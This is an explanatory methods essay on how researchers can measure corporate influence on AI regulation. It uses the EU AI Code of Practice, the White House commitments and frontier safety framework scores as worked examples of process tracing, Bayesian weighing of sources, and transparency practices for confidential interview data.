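Political scientists use the term "preference attainment" for how closely a final text matches what a party wanted, whatever the cause of the match.

Suppose a researcher rates a testing rule on a scale from 0 (no requirement) to 10 (the strictest version anyone proposed). A provider wants 0. The second draft scores 7 and the final text scores 4, so the provider got 3 of the 7 points it still wanted, or 43%. A safety group that wanted 9 was 2 points from its goal in the second draft and 5 points from it in the final text.

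Another provider might have wanted 4 all along and never contacted the drafters. It would get exactly what it wanted, so ranking companies by attainment would put it first, ahead of the company that lobbied, even though it did nothing to influence the text.

A party's influence is the difference between the final text and the text that would have emerged if that party had kept quiet. Nobody can observe the second text.

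| Final text if the provider had kept quiet | Provider's real effect |
|---|---|
| 7 (nobody else wanted a change) | 3 points |
| 4 (the drafters would have softened it anyway) | None |
| 9 (others were pushing for a stricter rule) | 5 points |

The published drafts are identical in all three cases. In the last case, they show a movement of 3 points, which understates what the provider achieved.

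Public positions can also be misleading. A company may publicly demand more than it would settle for, to leave room for bargaining. Researchers who compare the outcome with that demand may then conclude that the company got only part of what it wanted, even though it got everything it needed.

The scale adds its own error. If a second researcher rates the drafts at 6 and 5, the measured change is 1 point instead of 3, as could easily happen with the real testing rule. Researchers can reduce this error by scoring separate features, such as how many models a rule covers and how much access testers get, and by having two people score them without seeing each other's ratings. They should also choose the provisions before looking at the outcomes, because otherwise they will tend to pick the ones that changed.

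### Explanations that fit the same change

The invented move from 7 to 4 has at least four possible explanations, but much of the evidence that would distinguish them will be in papers outsiders can't see.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's lobbying | A dated request for this change, ideally with unusual wording that reappears in the next draft | A note showing that the drafters had decided before the request |
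| The drafters' own judgement | Earlier doubts about the rule; similar changes where nobody complained | Changes only where companies complained |
| Another party's pressure | A government's letter; a compromise in the form that government wanted | The government asked for a stricter rule |
| A legal limit | Legal advice citing a particular article; similar cuts wherever that article applies | An equally far-reaching rule that stayed in the text |

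There is some evidence for three of these explanations in the case of the exceptions to the actual testing rule. The chairs reported providers' objections, had raised the question themselves, and cited the AI Act. More than one explanation can be true. Perhaps the chairs already doubted that every model needed outside testing, and the companies' objections affected how wide they made the exceptions. Recital 114 could justify having exceptions, but it doesn't require the particular ones the chairs chose, so the legal explanation is incomplete at best.

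Distinctive wording is better evidence of a company's influence than common wording. Almost any company might ask drafters to be "proportionate", and they would probably use that word anyway. If a company proposes an odd phrase or a specific number and it appears in the next draft, coincidence is much less likely, though someone else may have proposed it first.

### Getting one's way without asking

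When drafters soften a requirement because they expect a company to reject it, their behavior fits what the political scientist Carl Friedrich described in the 1930s as the "rule of anticipated reactions."

Suppose the drafters in the invented example privately favoured 9 but published 7 because they thought the big providers would never sign anything stricter. A comparison of published drafts starts at 7, so it misses the 2-point drop.

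A provider can also look more influential than it was if drafters expected it to push back. Drafters who want to end up at 4 might open at 7 so that they have room to concede. The 3-point drop would then look like the result of pressure from the provider, and the provider might believe that too.

Drafters do not always give in to a reaction they expect. When the chairs set the security level at SL3 in the second draft, they wrote, "We anticipate feedback on this level of security mitigation." They published the requirement anyway, and the third draft kept the level.

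A researcher could look for this kind of influence by comparing the first draft with what the chairs had recommended in their own earlier publications. If several of them had argued for mandatory outside testing and then proposed something milder, they may have feared that companies would refuse to sign, but disagreement among the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs or advice from the Commission's lawyers could also explain the change. Asking a chair what the group considered and left out would be a more direct test, once the chairs are free to answer.

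### Coding the news

News reports can reveal contacts that do not appear in drafts. Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 articles for signs of corporate capture, by which they mean companies bending regulation, research or public debate to their own interests.

Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories. From these discussions and earlier research, they developed a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, private meetings, officials moving into industry jobs, playing down risks, and disregarding existing laws. They then applied the list to two sets of articles. The first was 25 articles chosen at random from 100 that researchers had collected through a private discussion forum. The second was 75 Reuters articles, narrowed from more than 24,000 search results, from the periods around the AI Act trilogues and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

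Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements, settled on final labels and dropped cases where one of them found the evidence too weak. Discussion can catch passages that one reader missed, but because the two initially agreed so little, another team could well get different totals.

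The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading the law, for example by ignoring copyright or privacy rules. The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

These results are good evidence of the range of tactics reporters have described and the arguments that go with them. For instance, six articles included both complaints about red tape and mentions of private meetings. A researcher could use those articles as leads, find out which officials attended the meetings, and ask for the minutes.

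The counts don't measure how often companies use a tactic, because they depend on the mix of articles in the sample. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, or about 12 of the 100 articles overall. If the same percentages held in a sample of 75 forum articles and 25 from Reuters, the overall figure would be about 31%, with no change in what the companies did.

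Collecting more articles wouldn't show how often companies use a tactic in negotiations, because reporters write about what they can discover and what seems newsworthy. Dozens of stories may cover one loud threat, and a successful private meeting may go unreported. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many negotiations took place and in how many of them a company used the tactic.

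Some of the labels also imply a judgement. "Playing victim" covers public complaints about unfair rules, but a company might complain because a rule is unfair. Birhane and colleagues state that their work is descriptive and doesn't address any causal effect on regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat corporate capture as an emergency therefore draws on more than these counts.

### Scoring companies on their promises

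Once a negotiation is over, researchers can check what companies promised and whether they did it. Wang and colleagues did this for the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the policies on catastrophic risk that companies published after the Seoul summit.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
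| What they scored | Companies' public evidence of keeping their commitments | The text of safety frameworks |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30, each yes or no | 65, each from 0 to 100%, with weights |
| Lowest and highest score | 13% and 83% | 8% and 34% |
| Typical score | Average of 53% | Median of 18% |

OpenAI scored 83% in Wang and colleagues' study and 33% in Stelling and colleagues'. The scores are compatible because the studies used different criteria. Wang and colleagues took theirs from the commitments themselves. Stelling and colleagues based theirs on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe the result as an aspirational benchmark. A company that combined the best provisions from all 12 frameworks in their study would have scored 54%.

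Two members of the White House study's team independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. The team published its evidence, so readers can catch errors. For example, the average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. If the other reported numbers are right, the 22.9% figure is wrong, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

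A company can also score well on a promise that doesn't apply to it. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-made content, many of them because they had no audio or image models for the promise to cover.

The frameworks study grades companies' written promises. Many lost marks for phrases such as "may consider", which leave them free to do nothing. Companies can also break firm promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although its framework promised to share such results. SaferAI, the organisation behind the frameworks study, had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and explains each score.

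xAI's framework also changed in a way that looks suspicious. A draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The timing suggests that xAI dropped limits its own model had broken, but it may have been planning to replace them anyway. The published versions can't settle it.

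Scores like these help show how useful a pledge was to the public, for instance whether it was specific enough to check and whether the company could point to anything it had done. They reveal very little about how the parties agreed on it. Months of lobbying may have turned a strict promise into a vague one, or the government may never have asked for more. A company may score well because officials won a real concession, or because it promised only what it was already doing.

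A company that persuades a government to accept a trivial promise, then keeps it fully, scores 100% for compliance. Another that keeps half of a demanding promise scores 50%, although it may have conceded much more in the negotiation and done more for safety. To judge what a pledge changed, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. The gap could reflect company size, since the first group included most of the largest AI developers, which publish more about their models and have bigger safety teams. It could also mean that the first group shaped the terms to suit itself. Inflection, a much smaller company that signed in the first round, scored 37%, which fits the size explanation better, but it was the only such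 company in the group, so this is weak evidence.

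## Combining sources and letting others check the result

Observers miss the closed sessions, interviewees defend their own part in events, leakers choose what to leak, and published drafts rarely show why a clause changed. Because these weaknesses differ, researchers can check one kind of evidence against another, which social scientists call triangulation, though this only helps if the sources could have disagreed. When the evidence about a single negotiation is mixed, researchers usually use process tracing, which tests rival explanations by looking for the traces each would have left.

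### Rival explanations and their traces

In *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, Ricks and Liu (2018) break process tracing into seven steps and recommend completing the first five before collecting any data. The researcher states the main explanation and its rivals, puts the known events on a timeline, and draws a diagram of how the cause would have produced the outcome. For each turning point in the diagram, the researcher notes what else could have happened and what would have followed. The last two steps are to look for evidence on the main explanation and then on its rivals.

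The White House commitments are a good case to practise on because the wording about which models they covered changed between July and September 2023, and the public record fits at least three explanations for the change.

| Explanation | Finding that would sink it | Finding that would strongly support it |
|---|---|---|
| White House staff spotted that the old wording would hardly bind the newcomers | The new wording first appeared in a company's email | A staff memo that points out the gap, written before any company raised it |
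| One of the first seven companies complained that rivals were getting off lightly | None of the seven discussed the terms with officials before the wording changed | A letter making that complaint, with a reply promising new wording |
| A newcomer asked for terms that suited it | Officials had settled the new wording before they approached any newcomer | A newcomer's marked-up draft that contains the new phrase |

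The middle column contains hoop tests. Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing adds little support. If the newcomers were in touch with officials before the wording changed, they could have asked for the change, but so could anyone else who was in touch. The right-hand column contains smoking-gun tests. Passing one strongly supports an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly, because a newcomer could have made its request by phone.

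*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes two further tests. Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but a single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science. The same clue can count as a different test depending on what the researcher assumes. Collier's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead man had an odd knife on him. The knife is a smoking gun if nobody would carry it innocently, and a straw in the wind if it is only a little unusual.

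### The arithmetic of two sources

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories, because evidence can have any strength. They measure strength with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if a rival is true. Bayes' rule then gives the updated odds:

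posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a testing clause disappeared from a draft code. The drafters may have deleted it because a provider objected at a workshop, or they may have already decided to cut it for legal reasons. Before looking at any evidence, a researcher considers the two explanations equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

Someone who attended the workshop then tells the researcher that the objection changed the drafters' minds. The researcher estimates a 60% chance of hearing this if it is true, and a 20% chance if the drafters had already decided, since the attendee could have misunderstood the discussion. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

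| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The attendee's account | 1 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The attendee, plus an equally strong independent source | 3 × 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The attendee, plus an article that only repeats the attendee | 3 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The attendee, plus someone who read the article but also saw part of the exchange | 3 × 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

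Once the researcher has heard the attendee, the article is equally likely to exist under both explanations, so it adds nothing. Researchers therefore have to estimate the ratio for a second source given what the first has already revealed. Sources are often only partly independent, as in the last row.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend treating the evidence as "this person said X" rather than as X. The researcher then has to ask how likely the person would be to say X if it were false. A lobbyist might take credit for a deletion whether or not they caused it, so the likelihood ratio for that claim could be close to 1.

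### Is 90% too precise?

Nobody can measure the chance that an attendee misread a room, so the 20% is a judgement, and small errors in such judgements multiply when clues are combined. If a researcher starts from even odds and gives each of six independent clues a ratio of 2, the odds reach 64 to 1, or about 98%. With a ratio of 1.2 for each, the result is 75%. The researcher would find it very hard to say whether a vague memo deserves a 2 or a 1.2.

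Fairfield and Charman accept that the numbers are partly arbitrary but still find them useful for locating disagreements and training researchers' intuition. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to doubts about whether the method is worth the effort, is more positive about what the method can add to qualitative research. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) reports a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that the method makes judgements that researchers had to make anyway transparent. A researcher who writes that two interviews "strongly suggest" a company's influence has also weighed them, but readers can't see how. If the researcher gives a ratio of 3 for each, a critic can reply that the second interviewee heard the story from the first, and both can see how that affects the result.

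This reply is convincing for the few pieces of evidence on which a conclusion depends, but giving a number to every clue would overwhelm readers with guesses. It is also sensible to repeat the calculation with less favourable ratios and report the range, or to publish only the ratios and let readers choose their own starting odds.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence on a logarithmic scale, like the decibel scale for sound. A likelihood ratio of 3 is about 5 decibels, which is noticeable but modest. They suggest that decisive evidence should reach roughly 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000. A study would need seven independent sources, each with a ratio of 3, to reach that level, and few studies of closed negotiations have that many.

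### How to find a shared origin

The easiest check is to trace each claim back to whoever first made it. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* and Kroet's Euronews report, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, both present the findings of Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two watchdogs that investigated the Code of Practice. Someone searching online would find three publications that criticise the companies' access, all based on one investigation. Kroet's report adds a denial from the Commission.

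Citations don't always show whether two sources are independent, so researchers also compare wording. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions concerns that several leading American providers had "privileged access" as the drafting neared completion. Nemitz and Oueslati used the same phrase about the same companies and the same weeks in June 2025. A careful researcher would count the two as one source unless the later paper had its own evidence. Shared mistakes are even better evidence of copying, because two independent witnesses are unlikely to give the same wrong date for a workshop.

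The same person or organisation can also appear under different names. Jimmy Farrell, whom the watchdogs quote on the providers' access, co-wrote the guide to the Code by Farrell and Emborg. Project DISCO, which asked for developers to be "better represented and heard" in the drafting, is a blog run by CCIA, a technology trade association. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reported that CCIA itself complained of a "disproportionate burden" on providers when the final text came out. A researcher counting industry voices should count Project DISCO and CCIA as one.

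Interviews are harder to check because people forget where they learned things. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a story that a newspaper had printed seven months earlier. The informant may know the story first-hand or may only have read the article. A researcher can ask how and when the interviewee learned each fact, and whether they have already spoken to journalists or campaigners about it. Otherwise, an anonymous insider could tell the same story to a watchdog and an academic, and readers would think it came from two different people.

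### Did privileged access weaken the Code?

The watchdogs' investigation and Alexander Peukert's article are the two fullest accounts of how providers took part in drafting the Code, and their authors have nearly opposite interests.

| | The watchdogs, April 2025 | Peukert |
|---|---|---|
| Did providers have their own workshops? | Yes | Yes |
| What could everyone else do live? | Submit and vote on written questions in crowded online meetings, without microphones or a chat | Attend four plenaries, where few people could speak |
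| Was the difference justified? | No, it gave large companies a structural advantage | Yes, because of the AI Act's wording and the providers' expertise |
| How did it affect the text? | Companies used it to get a weaker Code | He doesn't single it out, and says no one group determined the result |
| Which text? | The third draft | The final version |

The agreement in the first two rows is strong evidence, since Peukert had every reason to dispute the watchdogs' description if he could. A Commission spokesperson did dispute it, telling Kroet that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". But in its own description of the process, the Commission says that the providers' workshops helped to inform each round of drafting. It is therefore well established that the providers had extra access and that the drafters meant to use what they heard in the workshops.

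The two accounts differ much more on the effect. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that large technology companies "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than could have been". Peukert neither confirms nor denies this, and his confidentiality declaration would stop him from describing particular concessions. His conclusion about red lines is compatible with the watchdogs' claim, because a text can reflect everyone's red lines and still be weaker than if providers had only submitted written comments.

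### The discrimination clause

In the watchdogs' best example, the second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in confidential papers for this assessment to be optional, and the third draft made that change.

The two companies used identical wording, which the watchdogs take as a sign of coordination. That seems right, unless both copied a text from a trade association. Either way, the papers share an origin, so they are evidence of one joint request, not of two companies reaching the same view separately.

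Google and Microsoft gave the papers to EU member states, which raises another problem that the watchdogs don't discuss. If a government passed the request on to the chairs, the companies influenced the Code through ordinary lobbying that any group could attempt. To attribute that influence to privileged access, a researcher would need to show that the request came up in the workshops, or that the chairs gave it more weight because of the workshops.

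One rival explanation is legal. According to the watchdogs, providers now had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Both conditions come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Peukert notes that the AI Office had added a box to the second draft stressing this definition, so the lawyers may have wanted a narrower list anyway. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so it hardly required the drafters to make discrimination optional.

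Another explanation is political. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, says EU policy had moved towards cutting red tape since the AI Act's adoption, putting the Code in a difficult position. Its main example, an action plan from April 2025, came too late to affect the third draft but could help explain changes in the final text.

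These explanations overlap. Virkkunen made her promise a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, so the political pressure may have come partly from the companies. In such cases, Fairfield and Charman suggest using finer categories, such as "mostly lobbying", "mostly politics" and "both about equally". This is more honest than forcing a choice between two explanations, but it requires evidence that can tell these categories apart, and so far there is very little.

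A rough calculation shows how strongly the discrimination example supports the claim that the workshops gave providers extra influence over the change. Suppose the change had a 60% chance of happening if they did and a 40% chance if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 50% prior probability of extra influence to 60%. Someone could defend somewhat higher or lower numbers, but not a ratio of 10, because the legal and political explanations also fit the change well.

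CCIA's complaint about the final Code is weak evidence that companies lost. Trade associations complain about both strict and softened rules, so the complaint is about as likely whether companies won or lost (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Two papers in the German lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, object to overly prescriptive rules. Anyone can use them to confirm, without relying on the watchdogs, that there was lobbying for a softer text, but they can't show that the lobbying worked.

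The best-supported conclusion is that providers had better access and asked for changes, some of which the drafters made. The claim that the access caused those changes is plausible but unproven.

### Evidence that could decide it

Several records would help a great deal, and most of them probably exist:

- Minutes of the provider workshops. The Commission has indicated that it holds five sets. The watchdogs' sources said that participants never received the minutes they had been promised. If no provider mentioned discrimination in January 2025, the workshops become an unlikely cause of that change.
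- Dated drafts that the chairs never published. If a version from before the January workshops already listed discrimination as optional, those workshops can't have caused the change.
- The Commission's comments and legal advice on those drafts, which would test the legal explanation.
- Notes from the chairs' meeting with member states, held in the same week as the January workshops. They could show whether a government passed on Google and Microsoft's request.
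- The summaries of written feedback that, according to the watchdogs' sources, outside consultants prepared. Comparing them with the original submissions would show whether civil society's objections reached the chairs intact.
- Any version of the text that companies saw in June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati say a few had exclusive access, together with the changes made afterwards.

Researchers can get the Commission to release some papers of this kind. *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (Irish Times, 2026) describes a year-long effort to get letters that Meta, Google and Amazon sent to Virkkunen. Officials first refused, citing the companies' commercial interests, but released the letters on appeal. One was an email from Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, dated the day after the second draft of the Code came out. He complained about "regulatory delays",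 but in the passages the newspaper quotes he makes no request about any clause of the Code. Many such documents are likely to be this general.

Even with complete records, researchers wouldn't know what providers would have achieved without the workshops, since providers could still have written to the chairs, met them privately and lobbied governments. A researcher could take the clauses that providers criticised in writing and compare those they also raised in a workshop with those they didn't. If the drafters softened far more of the first group, the workshops probably mattered. But companies would use their workshop time on the clauses they cared about most, so the researcher would also have to compare clauses that providers had opposed about equally strongly in writing.

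The European Commission did not announce the chairs' planned workshop for civil society until after it had published the third draft. An activist from the rights group Article 19 told the watchdogs that organisers said only minor changes were still possible by then. If the unpublished drafts confirm this, the providers' workshops may have been an advantage mainly because they came early.

### Open data and promises to sources

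Readers can redo the calculation for the discrimination clause because the key facts are public. They usually can't do the same for a study that relies on confidential interviews, and political scientists have argued for years about what to do in such cases.

In 2014 the editors of more than two dozen political science journals committed to requiring authors to make their data available. Supporters argued that a reader who can't see the evidence has to trust the author, who may have misread an interview or quoted only the helpful parts. The following year, over a thousand political scientists signed a petition asking for a delay. Many who did interviews or fieldwork had promised their sources confidentiality, and worried that journals would reject their work or that people with something to lose would stop talking to them. Some also doubted that someone who hadn't been there could make sense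 of field notes.

The American Political Science Association's section on qualitative methods then organised a long consultation, the Qualitative Transparency Deliberations, which Political Science Now describes as a debate about how best to promote openness in qualitative research. Both sides have a good case. Requiring all data to be public would make it nearly impossible to study closed negotiations through interviews, but a researcher who can cite "a confidential source" without any check could claim almost anything. There are several compromises between these positions.

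**Annotated citations** add a note to a claim, with a longer extract from the source and an explanation of why it supports the claim. They work well for published drafts, lobby registers and documents released under access laws. In a study of JTC 21, researchers could use the notes to explain their reasoning but could not quote the working documents. They might be able to if the Commission acts on the European Ombudsman's advice to make the standards bodies more open.

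**Redacted transcripts** let readers see the questions and the context of a quotation. They suit large groups, such as AI researchers talking about their field in general, but not negotiators, because so few people were in the room that small details could identify a speaker. Once the researcher has removed the employer, the date, the clause and any distinctive phrase, the transcript may show only that someone raised an objection.

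**A second researcher with access** can read the full notes, check the quotations and coding, and publish a short statement of what they found. This is probably the best option for JTC 21. If the second researcher is also a registered expert, both can already read the same minutes and comments, so the check doesn't have to reveal a document to an outsider. The second researcher should be from another team, since co-authors share an interest in the result. Consent forms for company staff have to mention the second reader from the start. Some people will reasonably refuse, because every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

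**Embargoed archives** hold material until a fixed date. They suit the Code unusually well because the chairs' duty of confidentiality ends on 10 July 2030. A chair could keep dated notes now and deposit them once the duty ends. Depositing them earlier, even under seal, might count as disclosure and need the AI Office's approval. An embargo is much less useful for company staff whose secrecy agreements have no end date.

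An archive can't promise to withhold interviews if a court orders their release. Interviewers for Boston College's Belfast Project assured former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their accounts would stay closed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, subpoenaed some of the interviews, and the college eventually had to hand over part of the material. AI companies are involved in many lawsuits, so a researcher who stores interviews with their staff should take legal advice before promising confidentiality.

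**Advance registration** means filing the explanations and the expected evidence with a public registry before collecting data. It is the easiest compromise to use under secrecy rules because the file contains only the researcher's own expectations. A company that read the file might refuse an interview, but some registries record the file's date and let researchers keep it private for several years. Registration prevents a researcher from deciding afterwards that whatever they found was the decisive evidence. It doesn't show that an interviewee told the truth or that the researcher quoted them correctly.

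Process tracers often find explanations they hadn't thought of, and Ricks and Liu expect them to return to the early steps as new data come in. A registered plan therefore has to allow additions, each with a date and a reason.

The Commission is expected to review the Code by the middle of 2027. Before the review starts, a researcher could register a list of the clauses providers have criticised, marking which ones the legal and political explanations predict will change anyway and which should change only if private meetings with providers matter. The researcher could also ask the Commission for the minutes of each meeting soon after it takes place, while the officials who wrote them still remember what they meant by "some providers expressed concerns".
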